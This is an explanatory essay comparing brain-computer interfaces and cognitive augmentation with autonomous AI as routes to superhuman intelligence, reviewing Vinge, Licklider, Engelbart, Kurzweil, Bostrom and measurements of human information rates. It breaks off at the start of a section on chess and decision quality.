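# Will people merge with machines before machines think for themselves? Neural interfaces, cognitive prosthetics and autonomous AI

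## What would count as merging, and what would count as a thinking machine

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, stimulates the brain, or does both. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) reports that trials in people began in the 1990s and that most developers still aim at medical treatment. Some writers expect a person and a computer to become so closely coupled that they work as one thinking system, which is roughly what people mean by merging with machines. Other researchers are pursuing artificial intelligence (AI) that does intellectual work across many fields without a person directing it. Analysts disagree about which will come first. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a case for augmenting people first, while the philosopher Nick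 Bostrom argued that implants are not the decisive path.

People disagree partly because they define the two milestones differently. If merging means giving a paralysed person back her speech, and a thinking machine means one that does every kind of intellectual work as well as an expert, then merging has already come first, because implants have restored speech. If merging instead means a human-computer pair that outperforms the best computer working alone, and a thinking machine means one that can complete a long task while somebody checks on it, then the thinking machine is much closer. Choosing sensible definitions requires some knowledge of what the devices do.

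### From neuron to command

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron registers its individual spikes, while one further away registers only the combined activity of many cells. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) describes how software turns these signals into commands. The software first strips out noise and extracts features, which are stable aspects of the signal that the user can reliably change. A decoder then looks for patterns in those features and turns them into a command, such as moving a cursor left, closing a robotic hand or typing an E. The user sees the result and adjusts, forming a feedback loop.

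The amount of information a decoder gets from the brain varies a lot. In one common kind of speller that records signals through the scalp, letters flash on a screen while the user waits for the one she wants. About 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that stands out to her, the voltage over the middle and back of her head rises slightly. This signal carries only timing, so the software picks the letter that flashed just before the rise.

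*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, describes how speech implants usually work. A neural network converts the firing of neurons into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and a language model assembles those into sentences. The recordings come from the motor cortex and a neighbouring area, which prepare and issue commands to the muscles, and the essay likens the decoder to the repair of "a broken wire". The strongest speech decoders therefore detect attempts to move the lips and tongue, not private thought. In a partial exception, researchers have used brain scanners to reconstruct language that people heard or imagined from activity beyond the motor cortex, though participants could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else.

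All of that is reading, whereas in stimulation electrodes pass current into the tissue and change what the neurons do. Gordon and Seth call the two directions "inside out" and "outside in". Some devices are intended to do both. In November 2026 a Munich team tested a prototype with 512 surface electrodes during a tumour operation and then removed it. As Libnanews explained in *Munich*, the hope is that a paralysed person could command a robotic hand and feel what it touches. The team did not claim that the patient had controlled anything that day.

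Stimulation already eases Parkinson's disease and helps control epilepsy, and it can evoke a sense of touch. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite a study that followed five people for two to ten years and more than 170 million pulses. On average, the current needed to produce a sensation rose gradually. The investigators also recorded 53 brief sensations that outlasted the pulses, none of them painful. The more ambitious ideas of merging require sending facts and ideas into the brain, which is far beyond evoking a sense of touch.

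### Scalp, brain surface and cortex

The position of the electrodes limits what any decoder can do. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records through the scalp, has good time resolution, but Jain and colleagues put its spatial resolution at a few centimetres. *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that electrodes resting on the brain's surface avoid filtering by the skull and scalp and have millimetre resolution. However, a surgeon has to open the skull to place them, and they still record the pooled activity of roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons. An intracortical array, a set of fine electrodes inside the outer layer of the brain, can pick out a single cell.

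Even the best electrode arrays detect only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the human cortex. According to Gordon and Seth, the state of the art in 2024 was around 1,000 electrodes, each detecting a few neurons, while the cortex has some 16 billion. If each electrode detects four neurons, the array detects about one cortical neuron in four million.

*Advancing stroke rehabilitation* ranks devices as riskier the deeper they sit. Scalp devices cause mostly mild headaches and fatigue. For electrodes under the membrane that covers the brain, the review gives an infection risk of about 1–3% and a risk of symptomatic bleeding of up to 4%, and it places their overall risk between that of scalp devices and intracortical arrays. Xing and colleagues do not accept a ranking among implants. They argue that surface arrays carry different long-term risks, not necessarily smaller ones, and that the human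 studies are too small and too inconsistent in what they count to settle the question.

The data support Xing and colleagues. In a large record of intracortical array use, BrainGate, an American research programme, logged 68 device-related adverse events in 14 people over 12,203 days. Six were serious, and about half of the 68 were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector. Events per day of implantation can't be compared directly with a percentage risk of infection. The large, uncontroversial increase in risk comes from having surgery at all. A patient who cannot speak may gladly accept that risk, but a healthy person who can use a keyboard has much less reason to.

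### Four steps towards merging

Merging comes in degrees, and it helps to separate four of them.

1. Restoration: the device gives back a function that illness or injury took away, whether that is speech, movement or memory.
2. A better interface: a healthy person gets more done through the device than through a keyboard and screen.
3. Better thinking: the device measurably improves memory, attention or reasoning beyond the person's normal level.
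4. A superior joint system: the person and the computer together outperform the same computer working alone.

The line between restoration and enhancement can blur. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) count as enhancement anything that lifts a person's functioning above normal or adds a capability that normal people lack. A paralysed man who moves a cursor by thought arguably has such a capability, and they allow for a hybrid category of "therapeutic enhancements" to cover cases like his. For judging progress, though, his device counts only as restoration, because it gives him back the use of a computer, which other people have through their hands. The same goes for a memory implant that brings an injured patient back towards normal.

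Telling a better interface from better thinking is harder. Erler and Müller point out that a calculator gets someone to the right answer by doing the work for her, without improving her mathematics. They would call that augmentation, not enhancement. But an influential school in philosophy, known as the extended mind and discussed by Gordon and Seth, holds that notebooks and phones can be parts of a person's thinking. If so, nearly everybody already has better thinking, and this step draws no useful distinction.

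A fair comparison avoids this problem without settling the philosophical question. One group uses the implant, another uses the same software on an ordinary screen, and only the difference between their results counts as the implant's effect. An implant that just fetches search results faster is a better interface, however good the search engine. To count as improving people's thinking, it would have to help them remember or reason better than the same software does on a screen.

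Gordon and Seth doubt that this will come easily. Mental abilities are not located in single spots whose activity a device could increase, and they depend on chemical messengers and non-neuronal cells as well as on spikes. Holding two conversations at once would probably require reorganising the whole mental architecture. They grant that machine learning, given enough data, can find usable patterns without much understanding of the brain, and that the brain adapts surprisingly well to crude artificial input. Even so, they suggest that near-term enhancement devices may do little more than control apps on a phone.

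Unlike the others, the superior joint system is judged against a machine. A pair that beats the unaided person but loses to the computer alone fails the test, since the person is then only slowing things down. The test also gets harder whenever the machine improves, whereas a standard such as normal human memory stays roughly constant. A person and a computer working together through an ordinary keyboard could pass the performance test with no neural interface. That would not be merging, but it would show that people still add something, which a closer coupling might amplify.

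People also don't have to take the steps in order. A stimulator that sharpened a healthy person's attention would improve thinking without sending any commands to a computer.

### How much gets through

Whether an interface beats a keyboard depends partly on how much information the user can send. The standard measure is a formula that Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues popularised around 1998. If the user chooses among N symbols and the decoder gets the choice right with probability P, each selection carries B bits:

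B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is what a perfect decoder would deliver. The other two are never positive and subtract the uncertainty caused by errors. They are zero when P is 1, and they cancel the first term when P is 1/N (pure guessing), so B is zero.

A speller might offer 36 symbols (the alphabet and ten digits), select the right one 90% of the time and make five selections a minute. The three terms then come to 5.170 − 0.137 − 0.845, or about 4.2 bits a selection, which is 21 bits a minute or 0.35 bits a second. At that rate the user spells one five-letter word a minute, with one letter in ten wrong. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) applies the formula to a drawing system with ten targets and one selection every four seconds, and finds a ceiling of 0.83 bits a second if every selection is correct. A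 typist who hit three keys a second without error, on a keyboard with the same 36 symbols, would reach 15.5 bits a second.

The formula also overstates how much an interface communicates. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, point out that it assumes all symbols are equally likely and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Some real words are far more likely than others. Worse, the formula covers only the words the decoder supports. Jayalath and colleagues therefore multiply the information conveyed within the vocabulary by the chance that the vocabulary contains the word the user wants.

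The correction can reverse the ranking of two decoders. Suppose a user might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A decoder that covers only 50 of them and never errs conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, while one that covers all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits.

The best implanted decoder in the comparison conveyed 93.7% of the available information when scored this way against the word frequencies of film and television subtitles. The non-invasive decoders conveyed between 0.3% and 3.6%. The gap is real, but the comparison is rough because the implanted patients were trying to speak, while the volunteers in the non-invasive studies were listening to stories or watching films. Results also depend on what the user wants to say. One implanted decoder with a 50-word vocabulary scored 6.4% on everyday spoken English and 40.4% on the vocabulary that communication aids use.

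None of these figures measures thinking. Gordon and Seth suggest that the speed of thought may have upper limits that extra bandwidth cannot raise. If so, a channel much faster than a keyboard might not make its user any cleverer.

### Three steps for machines

Machine autonomy comes in degrees too.

1. Supervised work: the system carries out long tasks while a person sets the goal, checks progress and steps in when needed.
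2. Independent research: the system chooses questions, plans the work, notices its own mistakes and reaches sound results without human direction.
3. General expert work: the system does all intellectual work at the level of a human expert.

Whether a system has moved from supervised work to independent research depends on what people had to do along the way, not on how long it ran. A program may run for days and still rely on somebody to pick the problem and throw out the bad answers. General expert work, the third step, adds breadth. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far better than most people at one game but reached none of the three steps. An autonomous thinking machine, as the term is used here, has the independence of the second step and at least a good part of the breadth of the third.

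Superintelligence is an even higher bar. Erler and Müller quote Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition does not specify whether such an intellect has conscious experience, and neither do the three steps, which concern the work a system can do. It also does not specify how the intellect is built, so a merged person and computer could in principle qualify.

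### Coming first and deciding the outcome

The technology that comes first may not decide the outcome. To judge whether it does, an analyst has to consider what would have happened without it. An analyst could expect healthy people to be using a better interface before any machine does independent research, and still think the interface will hardly matter because machines will soon overtake everyone who uses it. Or autonomous AI may come first, and people who later couple themselves to it may still determine what it does.

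In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) builds a model in which a brain-computer interface alone helps for a time but then falls behind AI. The interface adds a machine's capacity to the brain's, and the machine's capacity can grow without limit. But Kitamura assumes that whatever makes a decision authentically the user's own must happen in the brain, and that the traffic between brain and machine cannot exceed the brain's own capacity. These assumptions cap how far someone can go with an interface alone while their decisions remain authentically their own, and AI ability, which grows exponentially in the model, eventually passes that cap. Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain with organoids, which are brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, this removes the cap with or without an interface, but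 the risk to the user's sense of identity rises with the amount of added tissue.

Kitamura's argument is weak evidence, because the conclusion follows from the assumptions and Kitamura measures nothing. A defender of interfaces would have to dispute the claim that communication between person and machine must grow as fast as the machine's ability. If a person can steer a powerful system by making a few large choices and leaving the details to it, even a slow channel might be enough.

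## Vinge's case for augmentation first

Vernor Vinge made the clearest early case for augmenting people in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a NASA symposium that March. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and used the word "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of the world would no longer hold. He saw four ways this could happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent on its own, or a large network and its users might do so together. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), and thought it was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

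Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). He gave a single range for all four routes, so he argued only that augmentation is easier, not that it will come first. AI can arrive earlier despite being harder if it attracts far more money and talent.

### Why building on a brain looked easier

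Vinge argued that augmenting people is easier than building a machine that matches them. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so an engineer who starts with a person has most of the work done, while one who starts with a machine must work out what people are and then build all of that. He also argued that interfaces keep improving even when nobody is aiming for superintelligence, because better access to information is useful at every stage. He remarked that most developers of intelligence amplification don't recognise it for what it is.

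Vinge offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an add-on to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution. Both ideas make it plausible that something new can grow out of a hybrid, but we can't infer from them how fast that would happen.

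Uncertainty about hardware gives the argument some support. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge thought that the singularity might then never happen. He didn't use this point to argue for IA, but one could, because a person working with a computer already has the power of a brain, however great that turns out to be.

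The premise that AI developers must understand people before they can match them has held up worst. The developers of today's language models trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text without first working out how people think. So the comparison that matters is between augmenting a brain and training a machine, and the essay doesn't show that augmenting is easier.

The premise about evolution is still true, but it supports Vinge's case less than it seems to, because an existing brain constrains augmentation as well as giving it a head start. Gordon and Seth, for instance, have doubts about enhancement because it would be hard to reorganise a mind that already works in its own way.

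### What Vinge expected of implants

Most of the projects Vinge recommended need no implant. He wanted displays that let people use their intuition to steer a program's search for better solutions, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He also wanted network access away from the desk, tools for groups, and mixed human-computer teams at chess tournaments. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all.

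Vinge puts direct links to the brain late in his list and is cautious in his estimates for them. He thought a link with a low bit rate seemed feasible, because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not need precise targets. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about 1 million bits a second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a high-bandwidth path to the brain's existing ones would be "vastly more intractable".

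The stroke patient is sending information out, while the optic nerve carries it in. If a megabit a second reached her brain, we would still know little about how much she could understand or how quickly she could answer. Even the lower figure, 100 bits a second, was ambitious. It is about six times the rate of the error-free typist in the earlier example, though bit rates are hard to compare.

The new path matters most for merging because it would give a healthy person something her senses don't already provide. Vinge suggested putting the electrode grid in place while the brain is still forming, and he proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he didn't expect success in the first years. This plan is hard to reconcile with his dates, because a person who received such a grid before birth would need about twenty years to grow up. Surgeons would have had to start by about 2010 for even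 one recipient to be an adult by 2030. Adults who wanted to merge would have only the existing paths.

Vinge had hoped to find that augmentation was clearly safer, but admitted that he hadn't. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that people carry millions of years of evolved hostility towards competitors. A mind built from scratch might be gentler. In his 2010 talk he was slightly more hopeful. He said an abrupt jump in human ability would not be especially safe, but augmentation could also proceed gradually.

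### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of a partnership between people and computers was more than thirty years old by then, and its first advocates didn't have implants in mind. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), a psychologist, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". Part of his evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. Once, he spent hours converting six sets of measurements into a comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see the answer.

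He reasoned that if a computer did the converting and plotting, the person could spend far more time on the important work that had taken only seconds. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. The obstacle was equipment. He asked for machines that many users could share, larger memories, better displays and programming languages closer to human speech. He also wanted speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, which some organisations were willing to attempt in five years.

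In the field's founding paper, Licklider treated the partnership between people and computers as temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider said that left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

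Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart offered a theory of how the joint system would improve. He treated a trained person and their language, methods and tools as a single system. He aimed to make the whole system show more intelligence than the unaided person by organising its parts better, not by raising "native human intelligence".

Engelbart's main example was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. It would first save writers some retyping. They would then draft more freely, because rearranging text would be easy, and after that they could keep more complicated notes and follow more complicated arguments. A small change in equipment would affect everything that depended on it. He thought people would normally change their habits gradually until those changes created a market for more radical equipment, but that deliberate research could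 speed this up.

He also tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it got larger when he hurried. He used this to ask how a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed. The experiment makes it plausible that a bad interface holds back thinking. It is much weaker evidence that an interface faster than a keyboard would improve thinking, because something other than the interface may be the limit by then.

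### Kurzweil and Stibel

The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the partnership as a literal merger. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects nanotechnology to extend the brain with layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud". He calls this merger the singularity and expects it around 2045. His main evidence is the falling price of computation. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote as it had in 2005, a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months.

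Kurzweil expects machines to think for themselves before people merge with them, although people often group him with those who expect merging first. On Science Friday he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 computers would be able to do anything a human can. The review in Publishers Weekly quotes him as expecting that "superhuman AI" will help to engineer the brain-computer interfaces. His forecast therefore puts thinking machines some sixteen years before the merger, which they would help bring about.

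Kurzweil's trend line also tracks the wrong thing, because cheaper computing improves decoders but doesn't make surgery safer or get tiny robots into the brain. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz made a similar criticism in Nautilus in 2022. He found the technology nowhere near the swarms of brain-exploring nanobots that Kurzweil had projected. Existing devices affected only parts of the brain and improved only particular abilities. In an undated interview, Kurzweil had called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Perkowitz noted that after ten years, a billion-euro European project had got only as far as modelling a mouse brain.

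In *The coming merge of human and machine intelligence*, the entrepreneur Jeff Stibel (2015) discloses that he had served as chairman of the implant company BrainGate. At least while he held that post, he had an interest in how readers saw the technology. He doesn't say in the article whether he still had a financial stake.

Stibel describes a paralysed woman who used implanted chips and a robotic arm to feed herself chocolate, and goes on to a world in which anyone's mind can connect to the Internet and telepathy is "no problem". The woman's case is evidence only that implants can restore a lost ability, and Stibel compares the device to a television remote control. He grants that implants require brain surgery and may take years to become common, and he expects caps and headbands to reach healthy people sooner. He thinks "Internet intelligence" may take a century.

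He expects people and networks to converge because he thinks intelligence belongs to networks, and that the brain and the Internet are both large, parallel and error-prone ones. The resemblance is loose, and plenty of large, error-prone networks aren't intelligent. He also warns people who want to copy the brain that the Wright brothers didn't learn to fly by dissecting birds. This point equally undercuts Vinge's assumption that machine builders must understand people first.

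### The co-evolution argument, step by step

These writers differ on dates and devices, but an argument for augmentation first can be put together from what they share. Elon Musk has since made a version of it for Neuralink, and Sam Altman another for Merge Labs. It runs roughly like this:

1. A person with good tools can solve problems that the same person can't solve unaided.
2. Each small improvement in the tools is useful enough for somebody to pay for it.
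3. Better tools change how people work, and the new ways of working create demand for tools that nobody wanted before.
4. The person keeps contributing something the computer lacks, so the pair stays ahead of the computer alone.
5. The coupling becomes close enough for the pair to think as one superhuman system before any separate machine reaches that level.

Step 1 is true, but it is very easy to satisfy and needs no neural interface. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) gave some of his students written hints for an invention problem and reported a 74% gain in "cognitive accuracy" over students without them. But he chose the hints to push students towards the kind of answer he counted as a success. If a sheet of hints counts as augmentation,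 then joint systems overtook unaided people long ago, and we can't learn anything about implants from that.

Step 2 fits ordinary computers very well, since personal computers, the Internet and phones all found buyers long before anyone knew where they would lead. Implants fit it badly because, although each new model may help paralysed patients, healthy people have little reason to accept surgery. That leaves no small, profitable steps between restoring lost function and offering a better interface. Stibel's headbands don't obviously fill that gap, because the signal from the scalp is poorer.

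The problem with step 3 is speed. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier* distinguishes tools from the "Human System" of skills, customs and methods, and says that the human side generally adapts much more slowly. It warns of "de-augmentation" when the two diverge. The loop exists, and again needs only ordinary computers, but it can't run much faster than people can change their habits. A machine that improves without waiting for its users doesn't have that limit, and developers have a strong incentive to build such machines to keep up with competitors.

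The argument depends mainly on step 4. Licklider had good grounds for it in 1960, when computers followed fixed instructions and he expected them to be clearly secondary at diagnosis and pattern recognition. Machines have since become strong at both. A defender can reply that people still choose the goals, and that this may be enough for a person and a machine together to do better than the machine alone. That has to be tested task by task, which requires no implant, and chess later provided a good test.

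Only step 5 requires a neural interface, because a superhuman team working through a keyboard would not count as merged. To make the person and the computer a single thinking system, the link would probably have to carry much more than commands, and so would need the new path that Vinge considered intractable. Success at the earlier steps is therefore poor evidence that step 5 will succeed.

### Augmentation as a passing stage

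In a more modest version of the argument, joint systems come first and then give way to minds that are mostly machine. Licklider held something like this view, and Kurzweil sometimes does too. He told WNYC Studios that people will become hybrids and that the non-biological part of their intelligence will come to predominate.

Fulbright expresses this as a ratio. If the person does an amount of cognitive work W_H and the computer does W_C, the augmentation factor is A = W_C / W_H, and the person's share of the work is 1/(1 + A). The person does half the work at A = 1, a tenth at A = 9, and a thousandth at A = 999. Fulbright sets no upper limit on A, but concedes that the underlying quantities are difficult or impossible to measure, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the idea than for testing it.

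People could do a small share of the work and still do the important part. Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's hope that computers would supply the processing power while the organic part supplied desires and goals. Licklider was more guarded, and said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also described "semi-automatic" systems, in which the remaining operators did only what nobody had managed to automate, and he did not count these as symbiosis. A joint system could become semi-automatic without performing any worse.

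Merging with machines differs in important ways from relying more and more on separate ones. A merged mind needs a neural interface, and it offers some continuity because the person is still there as the machine part grows. Growing reliance on separate machines needs only computers, and may end with the person outside the system altogether. By 2010 Vinge thought that the machine side had "a lot more headroom" and that biological life, in this context, "doesn't have legs". He still hoped that people and their early enhancements could keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them.

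Implants can play that role only if they arrive before machines can work without human help. Kurzweil's dates put them too late for this, so people working with computers up to 2029 would use screens and keyboards.

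## Bostrom's case that implants are not the decisive path

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares five routes to minds far beyond the human level: AI, copying a human brain into a computer, improving biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people. He thinks interfaces are unlikely to produce such minds, for reasons that would mostly hold even with better electrodes. He argues that most implants would give a healthy person little more than a screen already does, and that an implant that gave her much more would have to contain a machine that could think without her.

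### The argument in chapter 2

Bostrom begins with the risks of surgery. Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, and they can shift. One study of Parkinson's patients suggested that they can also impair thinking. A healthy volunteer would want a very large gain in return, so Bostrom didn't expect many people to use implants as enhancements "any time soon".

Bostrom thought large gains would be hard to find, because enhancement is much harder than therapy. An implant for a deaf or paralysed person replaces something whose function engineers roughly understand, such as the inner ear or a severed nerve. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what an implant would have to do to make someone more intelligent. It would also have to provide something the user couldn't get more easily another way. People hope for perfect recall, fast arithmetic and quick access to data, but a desktop computer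 already offers most of that through the eyes and hands.

The eyes are hard to improve on as a way of getting information into the brain. Bostrom puts the retina's output at nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex that receives it is highly adapted to extracting meaning from it. Engineers building a rival input would need both a new channel and a part of the brain that could interpret its signal.

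Bostrom argued that even if an implant could send more data into the brain, the extra data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. A device that upgraded all of them would be a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considered another name for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Anyone who could build such a machine could run it outside the body, without surgery.

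According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought it infeasible to copy knowledge straight from one brain to another, as some people hope to do. His reason was that brains have no standard format for representing concepts. Two people who both understand mortgages don't store that knowledge in matching patterns of neurons, so a device would have to translate between them, as language already does.

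Bostrom's argument works well for weak implants, which are less useful than a screen, and for extremely powerful ones, which are effectively AIs connected to a patient. It is weakest for devices in between, which can do some of the brain's work but not all of it.

### Therapy as a way to pay for enhancement

Bostrom's point about surgery is the most likely to weaken with time. Companies that treat paralysis or blindness have good reason to make electrodes smaller, safer and longer-lasting, and another company could then offer them to healthy people. For instance, a stimulator for severe attention disorders might appeal to someone whose attention is only slightly below average.

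In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of brain implants, Anders Sandberg agreed that the technology currently sells because it replaces lost function. He also pointed out that upgrading an implant, unlike upgrading a phone, requires surgery to remove the old one from the brain. New software would help, but the electrodes would stay the same while computers outside the skull kept improving.

Medical use can fund safer electrodes and may well lead healthy people to try them sooner. It does much less to answer Bostrom's other objection, that even a perfectly safe implant still has to do something a phone can't.

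### What a partial prosthesis could do

A device might take over short-term memory, for example, and leave judgement to the brain. If engineers can build such a device long before they can build a whole mind, the hybrid of brain and device could outperform both people and computers in the meantime. Bostrom's argument about the whole brain prosthesis doesn't rule this out.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of how much such a device could achieve. If a fraction p of a task runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

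S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If an implant takes over 30% of the work of solving a problem and does it 100 times faster, the person solves the problem only 1.42 times as fast. An infinitely fast implant would raise that to 1.43. For the person to become ten times faster, the implant must take over at least 90% of the work, which is close to what Bostrom meant. These calculations assume that the stages of thinking happen one after another.

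But partial help can still be worth a great deal. Preparation took up 85% of Licklider's "thinking" time, so he would have been 6.7 times faster without it, and ordinary computers now do much of that work. An implant adds something only if it removes a bottleneck that a screen can't. Someone who keeps forgetting the facts she needs, for instance, can already leave them open in a window.

Amdahl's law also covers only speed. A device that let someone hold twenty ideas in mind at once might lead her to thoughts she would never have had without it, however fast her brain ran. This is the strongest argument for a partial hybrid, but it holds only if the rest of the brain can use the extra capacity.

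### Ten bits a second

Bostrom gave no measurement of how fast people think. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed almost a century of experiments and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. The two Caltech biologists count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which gives

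2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English carries only about one bit a character, even on a keyboard with dozens of keys, because it is so predictable that most letters add little information. By Zheng and Meister's measure, the earlier typist, who hit three keys a second, would produce about 3 bits a second in English, compared with 15.5 by Wolpaw's formula. Meister explained the result differently to The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of them takes about 10 bits.

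To test whether typists are slow only because their fingers are slow, Zheng and Meister looked at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion took in 17.7 bits a second when he studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second.

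Ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude figure. The rates that Zheng and Meister list go up to 45 bits a second for reading and 50 for recognising objects. The rate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of 39 bits a second for speech as a stream of sounds and another of about 13 for speech as a stream of words. All these rates are far below those of the senses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, ten times Bostrom's figure for the retina. Even on Bostrom's figure, the eye sends about a million times more information than a typist uses.

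Elon Musk said that Neuralink's purpose was to build a high-bandwidth link to the brain, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer however many electrodes he had, and that he could use a telephone instead. In an interview for the University of Pennsylvania, a researcher similarly argued that people can read faster than they can understand and have enough muscles to type faster than they can make meaningful decisions.

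### Is output the real bottleneck?

Someone could fully accept Bostrom's retina argument, which concerns input, and still want an implant for output. The eye sends the brain millions of bits a second, while the hands and voice send out perhaps ten or forty, so output seems the natural channel to widen.

That works only if people have more to send than their bodies can express. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a reason to doubt it. Angle considers 14 major joint groups, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. Describing posture alone then takes about 465 bits a second, far more than anyone has been shown to use in making choices. He remarks that a 100-bit-a-second modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person decides to do. Although he works for Paradromics, which builds high-data-rate implants,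 he thinks the numbers undermine the idea that people are held back by their input and output.

Angle still wants many electrodes, partly because a decoder may need a detailed recording to extract a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate that takes only a few bytes to store. He also cares about the user's experience. Someone who throws a basketball into the left hoop when she sees a cat and the right hoop when she sees a dog makes a one-bit choice each time. A robot could throw the ball for her, but most of the fun would be gone. Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people could have a computer describe the scene, and Angle agrees that this is probably more useful than today's visual implants. But people who have lost their sight want to see again. These are strong reasons to restore movement and vision properly, but they don't show that implants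 would help a healthy person think better.

Other critics dispute how much the ten-bit figure covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. In a published comment, he and a colleague, Pruszynski, argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports. If they are right, a robotic limb could make good use of a fast interface. But Musk's argument needs faster deliberate communication, and the critics think the limit appears to hold there.

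A more serious gap is that every measurement comes from someone using a natural body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist and that its size is an open question, but doubts that a decoder could simply read it out. A word may become active in the brain before a better one replaces it, and someone may prepare a movement and then cancel it. The user has to select and confirm what she means before a decoded signal counts as her communication, and this takes time. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, and then diminishing returns.

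Jiang also suggests that the brain's pace is tied to the body's. Mammalian brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies, possibly because commands must reach muscles that work at similar speeds. This doesn't establish how fast abstract thought could go. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit, and added that nobody really knows why it exists. Without knowing the cause, we can't rule out that an implant would remove the limit. If an implanted user clearly beat the best typists, gamers and memory champions at their own tasks, that would be good evidence that it does.

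### Serruya and the bonobo

Making decisions at a faster rate wouldn't necessarily make them cleverer. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves conveys at most 4.9 bits, whether she is a beginner or a grandmaster. Bit rates don't measure how good the choice is, which is what most people care about when they talk about intelligence.

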